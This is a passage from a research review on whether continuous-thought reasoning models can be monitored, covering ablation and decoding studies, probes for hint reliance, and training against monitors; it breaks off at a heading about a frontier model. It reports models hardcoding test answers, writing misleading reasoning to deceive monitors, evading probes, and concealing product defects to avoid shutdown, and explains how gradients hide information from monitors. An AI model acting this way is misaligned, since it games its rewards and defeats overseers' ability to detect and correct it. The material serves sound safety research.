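Experiments on larger models gave different results. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to reason in words or in Coconut's thoughts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, they then replaced each model's reasoning about one question with its reasoning about another. Swapping written reasoning changed 53 to 75 percent of answers and lowered the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 62.8 to 43.4 percent. Swapping thoughts changed 8 to 23 percent of answers, and the same model's accuracy went from 60.9 to 61.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the thoughts are "uninterpretable placeholders".

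That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. The models had learned to produce thoughts on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that smaller models did not need them. Many MMLU questions also test knowledge more than multi-step reasoning. A model could easily learn to ignore its thoughts on such tasks and still depend on them in arithmetic.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defends the opposite view, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. It describes continuous thoughts as faithful encodings of reasoning steps and the early ones as "causal hubs". A linear map turned the thoughts into good approximations of the hidden states that accompany written steps. Small edits that pushed an early thought towards an answer changed the model's answer in 21.5 or 24.1 percent of cases, depending on the method.

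Their other measurements look much more like those of Zhang and colleagues. Removing every thought changed only 10.7 percent of answers. Inserting the thoughts from another problem changed 2.5 percent of answers, whereas inserting that problem's written reasoning changed 95 percent. Chang and colleagues give more weight to the direction of the effect. By their measure, the inserted thoughts moved the model towards the other problem's answer 48.3 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for written reasoning. But these shifts almost never changed the answer, so they are weak evidence that the thoughts carry the computation.

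The edits show that later layers respond to a thought, which they can do even if the original thought contributed little. The more effective edit took a single step along the gradient. This is useful for the argument about hiding because it shows that gradients can quickly find a direction that influences the answer, even in thoughts the model could mostly do without, and training has access to the same directions.

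*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* describes experiments that replaced one thought at a time with zeros. In several models this changed 10 to 20 percent of answers on GSM8k, and sometimes more, but mostly under 10 percent on questions about everyday knowledge. It changed fewer answers in models built on stronger base models, which may need their thoughts less on these problems. A thought often affected a later one directly, without going through the thoughts in between, whereas written steps mostly affected the next step. A monitor that sampled a few thoughts from the middle of the chain could therefore miss information that affects the answer.

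### A chess model with nearly constant thoughts

*The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to suggest chess moves. The training examples contained written explanations in five parts, such as king safety and threats, and each stage of a Coconut curriculum replaced one part with two thoughts. Performance collapsed at the third stage, so Kshirsagar continued with the model from the second. It produced four thoughts, wrote the remaining three parts in words and then gave its move. Reinforcement learning, with a gradient that reached the written tokens but not the thoughts, raised the share of legal moves from 48 to 61 percent. The share of moves that matched a chess engine's first choice stayed at about 10 percent, roughly what picking legal moves at random would achieve.

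Kshirsagar then altered or removed the thoughts, both before and after reinforcement learning. Replacing all four with a single average vector, the same for every board, left the share of legal moves unchanged at 48 percent before and 58 percent after. Random vectors of the same length did no harm either. Removing the thoughts lowered the shares to 44 and 57 percent, while replacing the thoughts with zeros lowered the shares to 1 and 9 percent. In a further test of the final model on 1,000 boards, removing the thoughts again did slight harm, and the average vector did no measurable harm.

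The average vector and the zeros both discard everything specific to the board, but only the zeros severely hurt performance. Most of that damage must therefore have come from giving the model an input unlike any in its training. The experiments in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* also used zeros, so their figures may overstate how much the content of a thought matters.

The chess model's thoughts hardly varied between boards. Thoughts from different boards had an average cosine similarity of 0.992, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. Vectors that similar can still differ by about an eighth of their length, which is more than enough to hide a few bits. But replacing the thoughts with the average vector erases these differences too, and the final model still played the same move on 92 of 100 boards, so it made little use of whatever the differences encoded.

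Kshirsagar also tried to read the thoughts with a Jacobian lens. In written chess reasoning, this lens identified the piece that the model was about to name in about 94 percent of cases, while the logit lens at the same layer almost never did. But the Jacobian lens returned mostly noise when applied to the thoughts. The other tests suggest that the thoughts contained very little, though an auditor who saw only this noise might suspect a private code.

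This result is narrow because the model still wrote three parts of its explanation after the thoughts, and could work out in words whatever the thoughts did not supply. Kshirsagar also trained each version only once. Another run gave the thoughts a gradient during reinforcement learning, through a Gumbel approximation similar to Havrylov and Titov's. The share of legal moves rose from 44 to 50 percent over the same number of training steps, a smaller gain than without the gradient. Kshirsagar points out that the approximation is biased, so the thoughts may have had nothing to add, or they may only have been harder to train this way.

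A similar pattern of results has led other researchers to the opposite conclusion. Kshirsagar discusses Switch, a latent-reasoning model based on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested on mathematics. Replacing its thoughts with zeros reduced accuracy from 100 to 33.3 percent, skipping them lowered it by 19 points, and replacing them with random vectors of the same length lowered it by 9.5 points. Its developers take this as evidence that the model relies on the thoughts. Only the last figure isolates the content of the thoughts, and it differs from the chess result, where random vectors did not reduce performance. The difference may come from the subject matter or from the choice of problems. The Switch test included only problems that the undisturbed model had solved, so disturbing the thoughts could lower the score but not raise it.

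### Recovering the steps of a calculation

Arithmetic is therefore the best place to look for hidden information that a model's answer depends on, and the logit lens recovers a good deal of it. In one example from Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Carmen completes three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each, and the model must find her total time. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In a GPT-2 Coconut model, 3 and 10 were among the top ten tokens for one thought and 30 was the top token for the next. Later thoughts decoded to 5 and 8, then 40, and finally 70.

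Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for such sequences automatically by starting from the final answer and working backwards, checking that each result appeared among the top ten tokens and that the numbers used to calculate it appeared earlier. They found the reference solution in 54 percent of the problems that this Coconut model answered correctly. Accepting other valid solutions raised the figure to 65 percent, and allowing the search to take numbers from the question raised it to 93 percent.

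For the other three models (both CODI models and the Llama-based Coconut), the search found a reference solution for 65 to 71 percent of correct answers when it could use the numbers in the question, and for 8 to 17 percent when it could not. Their thoughts mostly contained intermediate results, and the search filled in the rest. The search also ignored operators such as plus and minus, which rarely appeared in the thoughts. The often-quoted range of 65 to 93 percent therefore means that the main intermediate numbers were readable in the right order, not that the thoughts contained whole equations.

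To check for coincidence, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of five such solutions appeared only 2 to 8 percent of the time. This probably underestimates coincidental matches, because the search makes an allowance for numbers in the question, and unrelated solutions seldom contain those numbers. Still, chance is unlikely to explain most of such a large gap. The search also found a reference solution for 24 to 36 percent of wrong answers, usually alongside a wrong calculation that the thoughts encoded more strongly.

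Dilgren and Wiegreffe also used a second method, which did not require a known solution. They took the highest-ranked whole number for each thought, listed the calculations that could have produced it, and tested those calculations by changing the question. If a thought held 30 because the model had multiplied 10 by 3, then changing the 3 to a 4 should change the 30 to 40. For the GPT-2 Coconut model, they confirmed a complete solution for 93 percent of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such tests, and for 67 percent when each had to pass all three. For wrong answers, the rate was up to 62 points lower. They suggest that the model skips steps in these cases and is then more likely to miscalculate.

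This is good evidence that the decoded numbers follow the model's calculation. It does not show that the answer depends on those numbers, because the test changes the question rather than the thought itself. It also does not rule out additional information in the same vector. If these models did useful computation in directions that the logit lens misses, it would most likely be found among correct answers with no readable solution, which made up about a third of the total for three of the four models. But those solutions could also be unreadable because a number ranked just outside the top ten, or because the model reached the answer while reading the question.

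Readable numbers can also appear in thoughts that contribute little to accuracy. In experiments by Aswal and colleagues, the pause-token model's thoughts matched intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did. Yet removing the thoughts lowered its accuracy by only 5 points, compared with 16 for CODI. On ProsQA, the pause-token model also reproduced the pattern that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as a search through several paths, although it never fed a vector back. The training curriculum therefore seems to produce these patterns largely by itself.

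Aswal and colleagues came closer to finding the load-bearing part of a thought by using the gradient. For each thought position, they computed the slope of the loss with respect to the vector on many problems and found the few perpendicular directions that accounted for 95 percent of the squared size of these slopes. If the columns of $B$ are those directions, then

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,BB^\top h$$

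removes the part of the thought along them when $\alpha = 0$ and amplifies it when $\alpha > 1$. In arithmetic, removing this part lowered the accuracy of every model, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. On ProsQA, removal did no harm, but strong amplification changed Coconut's answers more often than amplifying random directions did. So even where a model doesn't need its thoughts, they can still influence the answer.

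The next step would be to compare these directions with those that the unembedding matrix reads. A logit lens would miss much of what the model uses if the directions lay mostly along the matrix's weak directions, but would at least respond to it if they lay along the strong ones. Aswal and colleagues leave identifying what the directions represent to future work. Without this comparison or the replacement test, the arithmetic experiments show that the same vectors contain readable content and content the model uses, but not how much the two overlap.

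### Detecting reliance on a hint

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether a monitor could detect that a hint had changed a model's answer. They ran the model on each question with and without an added sentence in which the user suggests an answer, for example "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". They counted the model as relying on the hint if it gave the suggested answer with the sentence and a different answer without it. They gave the monitor only the run with the hint.

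The hinted answer was always correct, so the monitor had to distinguish a model that followed the hint from one that would have been right anyway. If the hint were wrong, a monitor could detect reliance just by comparing the answer with the hint, because the model would almost never give that wrong answer by itself.

All the models started from a Llama model with one billion parameters. One answered directly, one reasoned in words, and two used continuous thoughts (CODI and its SIM-CoT variant). The released CODI and SIM-CoT models did worse on GSM8k with a correct hint than without one, so Ferreira and colleagues trained every model further on examples with hints. Afterward, all of them answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time when given a hint. The researchers saved versions during training to compare monitors at different levels of reliance on hints.

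The table below gives each monitor's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen case of reliance higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1. The values are averages over the saved versions, accurate to about 0.01. Two monitors were language models trained to classify text. One received the question and the monitored model's visible output, and the other also received the top ten logit-lens tokens for each thought. The third monitor was a probe on the hidden states at the answer tokens. The mathematics questions came from GSM8k and the others from ECQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

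| Model | Task | Visible text | Text plus decoded thoughts | Probe on answer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | Mathematics | 0.87 | – | 0.91 |
| Reasoning in words | Mathematics | 0.92 | – | 0.91 |
| CODI | Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| SIM-CoT | Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Direct answers | Question answering | 0.71 | – | 0.94 |
| Reasoning in words | Question answering | 0.68 | – | 0.81 |
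| CODI | Question answering | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| SIM-CoT | Question answering | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

In mathematics, decoding the thoughts made the text monitor almost as good as the probe and a monitor that read written reasoning. In question answering, decoding did not help, and the probe did much better than the text monitors for CODI but no better for SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT's own step decoder scored 0.83 in mathematics, worse than the logit lens, and 0.80 in question answering, slightly better than the logit lens. But its question-answering translations had collapsed into one uninformative pattern beginning with "People", so the monitor must have relied almost entirely on the question and answer.

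The gap between 0.77 and 0.91 for CODI does not show that its thoughts contained information about the hint that the decoder missed, because the probe read the answer tokens rather than the thoughts. Those tokens can take information directly from the question through attention. The model that answered directly had no thoughts, and its probe still scored 0.94, so the signal can reach the answer without passing through a continuous thought.

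Ferreira and colleagues also trained probes on the thoughts alone and compared them with monitors that read only the decoded thoughts. The probes mostly did better in mathematics. They also had some advantage in question answering, but scores there were generally lower. This is the study's most direct sign that decoding misses something in the thoughts. However, a probe can combine hidden states from several layers, while the monitors received ten tokens per thought. The missing signal could have been in lower-ranked tokens or earlier layers, rather than in a direction that no vocabulary-based decoder could read.

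A successful probe also shows only that information is present, not that the answer depends on it. Ferreira and colleagues note that other studies had found models could answer such questions equally well without their thoughts, so a trace of the hint in those thoughts need not have influenced the answer.

The hints were correct, so when a model nearly always repeats them, predicting reliance is almost the same as predicting which questions it would otherwise have got wrong. A monitor can do this partly by recognising difficult questions, which may be why a text monitor scored 0.87 in mathematics for the model that answered directly, with no reasoning to read. The probes could likewise have detected the model's uncertainty about a question rather than a record of using the hint.

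Written reasoning was no easier to monitor in question answering, and Ferreira and colleagues suggest this is because it contradicted the model's answer less often than in mathematics. In mathematics, a model that followed the hint usually wrote a calculation that led to a different number from its answer. The answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79 percent of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4 percent of cases where it did not. In question answering, where many arguments can support the same option, the figures were 26 and 7 percent. When the researchers created more contradictions by replacing the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with reasoning from other questions, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82. The model that reasoned in words could thus conceal its reliance on a hint by writing a plausible argument, without using a code.

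The probes on latent-reasoning models were also less dependable on new kinds of questions. On SIQA, a test about social situations, CODI's probe fell from 0.91 to 0.74 and SIM-CoT's from 0.78 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. The probe for the model that reasoned in words fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. On a new mathematics dataset, all the probes kept most of their accuracy. A monitor with access to the hidden states may therefore still work poorly outside the conditions it was trained in.

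### A model trained to reason harmfully

In Ferreira's experiments, the hint was visible in the question. Ramjee tested whether a probe could detect harmful reasoning that did not show in the answer. He used 12,000 short scenarios in which someone can act morally or immorally, such as by repaying a loan or lying to avoid repaying it. For each scenario, GPT-4o wrote five steps of moral reasoning and five of immoral reasoning. Ramjee trained a GPT-2 model on these steps, using a Coconut curriculum that gradually replaced them with continuous thoughts.

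Two special tokens, T and O, controlled the behaviour. When only T appeared in the prompt, the training example contained immoral reasoning followed by a moral action. O made no difference by itself. When both appeared, the reasoning and the action were both immoral. On 1,000 new scenarios, the trained model chose the moral action 94.2 percent of the time with neither token, 93.8 percent with O alone, 91.7 percent with T alone and 12.4 percent with both.

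Ramjee trained a separate probe on each of the six thoughts to distinguish prompts with both tokens from prompts with O alone. These two kinds of prompt led to different actions. He then tested whether the probes could distinguish prompts with T alone from prompts with neither token, which led to nearly the same actions. The probe on the first thought was right 89.4 percent of the time. Accuracy fell with each later thought, to 58.3 percent on the sixth, where guessing would give 50. The probe on the sixth thought still scored 88.7 percent on the comparison used for training.

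Ramjee concludes that the model forms a harmful plan early and suppresses it before answering, so monitors should concentrate on the first thoughts. But the token T marks the harmful cases in both comparisons, so the probe may have partly learned to detect T in the prompt. That signal could fade over six thoughts even if the model had no plan to suppress. Adding a third token with no effect on the reasoning would have helped distinguish these explanations.

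It is also unclear how much the thoughts determined the action. The model can attend directly to both tokens in the prompt when it writes its answer, and Ramjee did not swap or alter any thoughts. The share of moral actions under both tokens rose from 12.4 percent with six thoughts to 43.7 percent with two. This suggests that the thoughts carried part of the computation, but the comparison is confounded because the model was trained to write four steps after two thoughts and only two steps after six.

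Most importantly, the harmful reasoning did not emerge from ordinary training, because Ramjee put it in the training data and taught the model to follow it with a moral action. A model that reasons in words could learn the same combination from the same examples, but anyone could read its immoral steps. The experiment shows that acceptable answers don't guarantee acceptable reasoning, and that a simple probe can help detect harmful reasoning when developers have labelled examples. Ramjee did not try to translate the thoughts into words, so the experiment does not show that a decoder would have missed the harmful reasoning.

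### Small models and copied solutions

All these experiments used models that are small by current standards, from 124 million to 14 billion parameters, with only a handful of thoughts. The effect of size is hard to predict from them. Stronger base models depended less on any single thought, so a decoder would have less to miss. But when Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved Coconut from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model, the share of solutions they could confirm fell by up to 49 points, while CODI's share changed by at most 8. Harder problems could also make larger models depend more on their thoughts, as arithmetic did for the small ones.

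The models also learned by imitating written solutions, which probably explains much of their readability. If a thought lowers the loss by helping to predict the next written step, an easy way to do that is to store the previous result in a form close to a word. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the logit lens may fail on models with weaker ties to natural language, such as those that learn to reason in vectors during pretraining. Even small changes in training can matter. When Aswal and colleagues mixed the stages of the curriculum, the ProsQA pattern reversed, and the probability on possible next steps fell at later thoughts instead of rising.

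Training also gave these models no incentive to make their thoughts unreadable. Ferreira and colleagues trained their models to use hints, but the loss did not penalise thoughts that revealed hint use. They leave open whether latent reasoning would still expose reliance on a hint under optimisation pressure such as reinforcement learning, and which probes would continue to work.

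## Experiments in which a monitor's verdict enters training

Ferreira and colleagues did not test optimisation pressure, which is most direct when training uses a monitor's verdict. Developers can use the monitor only to watch the finished model, subtract its verdict from the reward as a plain number, or add the verdict to the loss as a differentiable term, so that gradients pass through the monitor. The theory predicts a different contrast between sampled tokens and continuous thoughts in each case.

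### Three positions for a monitor

A monitor whose verdict isn't used in training gives a model no direct incentive to hide anything, but it can still create some pressure through selection. Korbak and colleagues point out that developers who use a monitor to find and repair exploitable training tasks may put evolutionary pressure on the reasoning over many training runs. The models that developers keep could be the ones whose misbehaviour the monitor misses. Choosing between whole runs conveys far less information than a gradient, so this selection should act slowly, and about equally on sampled tokens and continuous thoughts.

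When a monitor's verdict is part of the reward, a model that reasons in words has to find a way to satisfy the monitor by trial and error. It can behave better, leave the misbehaviour out of its text or develop a hidden code.

With continuous thoughts, a plain verdict may have no effect at all. Coconut produces the same thoughts in every attempt at a problem, so the verdict cancels out in GRPO, which is the difficulty that Jung solved with dropout. To train against the monitor, developers have to vary the thoughts, for instance by adding noise. Let $h$ be the noisy thought, $L$ the loss on the answer, $M$ the monitor's suspicion and $\lambda$ the weight that developers give it. The training signal is then

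$$-\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[L(h)+\lambda M(h)] = -\mathbb{E}[\nabla L(h)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[M(h)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(h)\big].$$

Training can use the pathwise gradient for the answer term but needs the noisier score-function gradient for the verdict term. It therefore has to find by trial and error which thoughts look suspicious, but it can follow the gradient of the answer loss to other ways of carrying the same information. When a model reasons in words, training must find both by trial and error.

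A monitor inside the loss removes the remaining trial and error for vectors. Suppose a later step needs one bit, such as whether the model has spotted a flaw in the grader. The thought can carry this bit with strength $r$ in a direction that the monitor reads and with strength $c$ in one that it misses, and the later step responds equally to both. Developers penalise the readable signal by $\lambda r^2$. Training also applies weight decay, a common small penalty on large weights, with coefficient $\mu$:

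$$L = \log\big(1+e^{-(r+c)}\big)+\mu(r^2+c^2)+\lambda r^2.$$

Setting both slopes to zero gives $c/r = 1+\lambda/\mu$. With $\mu = 0.01$ and no monitor, both strengths settle at 1.68, and the later step gives the true value of the bit a probability of 96.6 percent. With $\lambda = 0.99$, the readable strength falls to 0.028 and the unread one rises to 2.80. The monitor's signal is then 60 times smaller, but the probability falls only to 94.4 percent.

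*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* comes closest to testing this prediction. The training loss included a discriminator's judgment of each map. Although the discriminator kept learning throughout training, the generator still learned to hide information about the photograph in the map without the discriminator detecting it.

A differentiable monitor brings no such advantage for text unless developers approximate the sampling step, as Havrylov and Titov did. But a model that writes text also has hidden states, and developers can include a probe on those states in the loss, just as they can include a decoder of continuous thoughts.

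### Penalising suspicious text

The best-known experiment on text is in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI. They took a model that exploits flaws in its training tasks and compared training on the task reward alone with training that also penalised reasoning a monitor found suspicious. Later papers summarise the result the same way, saying that the penalised model learned to keep misbehaving without showing it in its reasoning.

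OpenAI ran that experiment on closed internal systems. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports the same effect in open models on two programming tasks. A model could earn the reward honestly in one task, but only by cheating in the other.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained Qwen models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks that each contained a flaw:

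- In a programming task, the model saw two tests and could pass them by writing the expected answers into the code. A third, hidden test revealed whether the program really worked.
- In a mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer.
- In a third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language. The grader checked only whether the result compiled, so a meaningless statement could pass.

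A second Qwen model read the problem and the reasoning and judged whether the first model was cheating. Adding this verdict to the reward lowered the monitor's accuracy on all three tasks. In programming, the model cheated less for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, then learned to deceive the monitor and went back to cheating. Cheating still spread more slowly with the penalty than without it. The researchers had made the flaws easy to find, with examples of cheating before the programming task and hints in the mathematics prompt, so the results do not show how often such behaviour would arise unprompted.

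For a follow-up in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) chose one of the programming models that deceived the monitor most. It cheated in 86.3 percent of its attempts, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught 1.4 percent of those cheating attempts.

### Misleading text without a hidden code

That model's reasoning was readable and contained no cipher, but it described something other than what the model went on to do. The model often described a general solution to the problem, then wrote a program with the expected answers built in. In the mathematics task, its reasoning included correct intermediate steps before the model gave a negative number.

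Ratings by another language model confirm this. On a scale from 0 to 4, the legibility of the reasoning stayed above 3.9 on all three tasks, with or without the monitor in the reward. Coverage, meaning how completely the text contains the reasoning behind the answer, was even rated higher with the monitor in the reward, rising from 0.8 to 1.7 in programming and from 2.1 to 3.3 in mathematics. But the monitor did worse in the same comparison. A developer who tracked only these ratings would have thought the reasoning was becoming more transparent.

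The models could cheat while writing misleading text because cheating took little reasoning. Giving a negative number requires no intermediate steps, so there was nothing to encode. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) makes a similar point about the OpenAI experiment, which did not show that the model used the suppressed reasoning for computation. These results are therefore evidence that training against a monitor makes text a less reliable source of information, but they provide little evidence about whether training can make a model encode information it needs for its computation.

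A latent-reasoning model could also evade a decoder by producing thoughts that decode to a plausible calculation and then ignoring them. The models that got the same answers without their thoughts could already do this without losing accuracy. A falling monitor score would not show whether a model was doing this or hiding information in a direction the decoder doesn't read, so a comparison with vectors needs a carefully defined outcome.

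### Pressure from the answer alone

Keeping the monitor away from the reasoning does not fully protect the reasoning. In the mathematics and Lean tasks, Anwar and colleagues found that the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply even when the reward depended only on the final output, and that the reasoning became less informative about what the model would produce.

Training a model's answers to look good can also change its reasoning. One explanation, noted by Korbak and colleagues, is that some of the same weights produce both. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls this parametric spillover and distinguishes it from conditional spillover, which works through the text. An answer tends to repeat what the reasoning has just mentioned, so if training penalises answers that mention cheating, chains of thought that don't mention it lead to better-scoring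 answers and become more common. In either case, the model may go on cheating.

Neither mechanism fits the mathematics task perfectly, because nothing in that task penalised an answer for looking bad. The reward flaw may be enough to explain the result. Once any negative number earns full reward, the answer no longer depends on the calculation, and training does not reward keeping the two connected.

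Rewarding only outputs does not always have this effect. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two models, of 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on tasks with checkable answers and no deliberate flaw. They measured monitorability by multiplying the share of target cases that a monitor flagged by the share of other cases that it correctly passed. The average score across the two models rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps, depending on the training data, and changed by between −0.04 and 0.09 over the next 500. The gains were largest when the training data included instruction-following tasks, and better task performance did not reliably bring better monitorability. The gains were associated with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than with answers that depended more on the reasoning. A higher score therefore need not mean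 that the text carries more of the computation.

A penalty on the answer should affect continuous thoughts more directly than it affects written reasoning. If developers penalise an answer for mentioning a fact, and the penalty is differentiable, the pathwise gradient carries it back to every thought. The penalty can also affect the thoughts through the weights they share with the answer, as it can with written reasoning. The model could respond by discarding the fact, moving it or merely no longer repeating it in the answer, and the theory does not settle which. *A Concrete Roadmap* similarly leaves open whether, in text, spillover from the answer to the reasoning could ever produce encoded reasoning.

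### What trial and reward can achieve

Some researchers have studied evasion to find out how much protection the lack of a gradient provides. The forum post *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* reports that reward taught a small model a hidden code in a simple task, but that exploration made this difficult. This supports the argument's account of text, because the obstacle was finding the code in the first place, the step where words and vectors differ most in the one-bit example. The model did learn the code, however, so the obstacle can be overcome. Larger models may explore better, production training uses many more samples, and a model with good control over its written reasoning might not need to find a code by chance.

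Schulz and colleagues found that hidden reasoning in text was much harder to learn than hidden messages, although models could learn it in favourable settings. To send a hidden message, a model has to encode something it already knows, but to reason in a code it must also repeatedly read the code back and compute the next step from it. The one-bit example and most of the experiments with small networks concern messages, so they probably understate how hard it is to learn a reasoning code in words. Continuous thoughts may avoid much of this extra difficulty, since gradients can train the whole sequence. This is a prediction, and it should be treated cautiously because small latent-reasoning models make only weak use of their thoughts.

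The other finding goes against the argument. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that language models trained with reward alone, with no gradients through the monitor, learned to evade some types of activation probe but not others.

A model can therefore learn to change its hidden states in ways the monitor misses without using the monitor's gradients. This weakens any version of the argument in which those gradients are essential. They might still make evasion faster, because success by trial and reward doesn't show how many attempts gradients would have saved.

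The models in that experiment wrote ordinary text, so the risk also extends beyond latent-reasoning models. A developer who rejects continuous thoughts but puts a probe's verdict in the reward may get hidden states that the probe can no longer read, so the training signal can matter as much as the architecture.

Probes look more reliable when training does not use them. In *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a text monitor was the only monitor used in the reward, and the model learned to deceive it. Simple probes on the hidden states behind the written reasoning still caught most of the cheating. The vectors therefore held information about the cheating that the words no longer revealed, although one might expect words to be easier to monitor than vectors. This gives developers a reason to reserve some probes for auditing, though these probes could still become less reliable if developers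 use them to choose between training runs.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Training can also use a monitor's verdict to make reasoning easier to monitor. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) does this with a fixed judge model, then evaluates the result with three other models. Anwar and colleagues tried rewarding the model whenever the monitor's verdict was correct, whether or not it was favourable. This method requires knowing the correct verdict for each output, and it trains the model only on properties that someone has labelled.

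Their main proposal uses no monitor or labels. It rewards reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict. For each problem $x$, the software samples $n$ chains of thought $z_i$ with outputs $o_i$, and scores each output under every chain in the group:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's probability and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. Suppose there are two chains and the output is the single token "60". If "60" has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after the other, the reward is $\log 0.9 - \log 0.5 \approx 0.59$. If both chains contain only the remark that the problem needs careful thought, and "60" has a probability of 0.5 after each, the reward is zero. On average, $r_i$ estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much the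 reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the problem does.

A private code would also score well, because the formula measures only whether the model itself can use the text. In the follow-up, Anwar and colleagues therefore limit how far the model may change its response to a given chain of thought. They measure the change with the $\chi^2$ divergence, $\sum (p-q)^2/q$, where $q$ holds the original probabilities and $p$ the new ones. Suppose the original model cheats half the time after either "thus" or "so", and the trained model uses the words as a code, cheating 90 percent of the time after one and 10 percent after the other. The divergence after either word is $0.4^2/0.5 + 0.4^2/0.5 = 0.64$, which exceeds the limit of 0.4 in their programming experiment. The limit discourages new codes, but not the use of wording to which the original model already responded. The method also ignores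 differences among the most informative quarter of chains, so training concentrates on the rest.

The researchers tested this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor in different ways. One was the cheating programmer. The table shows the results in percent, averaged over several training runs except in the top row:

| Further training | Cheats | Solves the problem | Cheating caught | False alarms |
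|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4 | 26.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Reward for informative reasoning, no limit | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Reward for informative reasoning, with limit | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

With the full method, undetected cheating fell from about 85 percent of all attempts to about 17 percent. Most of this drop came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed almost two thirds of the remaining cases. The old model wrote correct programs when it received the new model's reasoning. Training had therefore mostly replaced the misleading text with reasoning that led to honest solutions, and had only partly made the model reveal what it was doing.

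The second model was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which had been trained with a reward for shorter reasoning. After that training, its combined rating for legibility and coverage on difficult science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56 percent of the loss and kept 80 percent of the reduction in length. Simply rewarding longer reasoning did about as well here, so this is the weakest of the three results.

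The third was the same base model in the role of a customer-support agent. Training on invented documents had taught it to conceal product defects, and further documents described a monitor and the threat of shutdown if the model's reasoning revealed the concealment. The model's reasoning became less revealing even though no monitor took part in training. Keeping verdicts out of the reward therefore does not help if the model learns about the monitor by reading. After the model was trained to reason informatively, it denied real defects in 24.5 percent of cases, down from 55.6 percent, and the monitor caught 93.1 percent of the remaining denials, up from 39.5 percent.

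The method also helped a model that had not been degraded. A monitor read part of the model's reasoning on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and predicted whether the answer would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 63.8 to 74.6 percent, although the reasoning became about a tenth shorter. A probe also improved, from 71.4 to 80.2 percent.

A model that understands the objective might try to game it. In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues told GPT-OSS-120B that the grader rewarded reasoning that let it predict the answer. The share of reasoning chains that stated the answer at least twice rose from 4 to 55 percent, but a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1 percent. The researchers have not yet tested whether the gains persist under further training or determined attempts to evade the monitor.

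Applying the objective to continuous thoughts would be unsafe, because it rewards information that the model can use, and in a vector that information could lie entirely in directions that a decoder misses. The limit gives written text some protection by tying the model to meanings it learned from human language. For vectors, developers could instead reward thoughts whose translation, turned back into a vector, still leads to the same output. This would turn the replacement test into a training objective, but the translator could then develop a private code.

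### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to apply the same training pressure from a monitor to two matched models, one that reasons in words and one that reasons in continuous thoughts. Ferreira and colleagues come closest because they used the same base model and tasks for both kinds of reasoning, but none of their monitors influenced training. For future designs, they suggest reserving some of the thoughts for direct supervision so that a monitor can read them.

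Their mathematics task would be a reasonable starting point, because monitors of written reasoning and of decoded thoughts did almost equally well on it. If one monitor began with a large advantage, its later decline would be hard to interpret. The task would need a flaw that a model could exploit only through several steps of reasoning. Otherwise both models could evade their monitors by producing an irrelevant calculation, as the cheating programmer did.

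Researchers would then train each model with the monitor kept out of training and, in a separate run, with its verdict in the reward. The models that think in vectors would also get a run with the verdict in the loss. Researchers would record how much computation each run used before the monitor failed, and use the replacement test to check whether the information it missed still affected the answer. The theory predicts that the monitor would start to miss information that affects the answer soonest in vectors with the verdict in the loss, and latest in words. If the monitor failed after the same amount of computation for vectors and words when its verdict was in the reward, the pathwise gradient would matter much less in practice than the one-bit example suggests.

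## Measurements on frontier models

Most of the models in these experiments were far smaller than the ones people use every day. Outsiders rarely know the architecture of frontier models in detail, so they depend largely on tests published by developers and government institutes. The richest set of these tests covers GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026.

### The dispute over Astra's architecture

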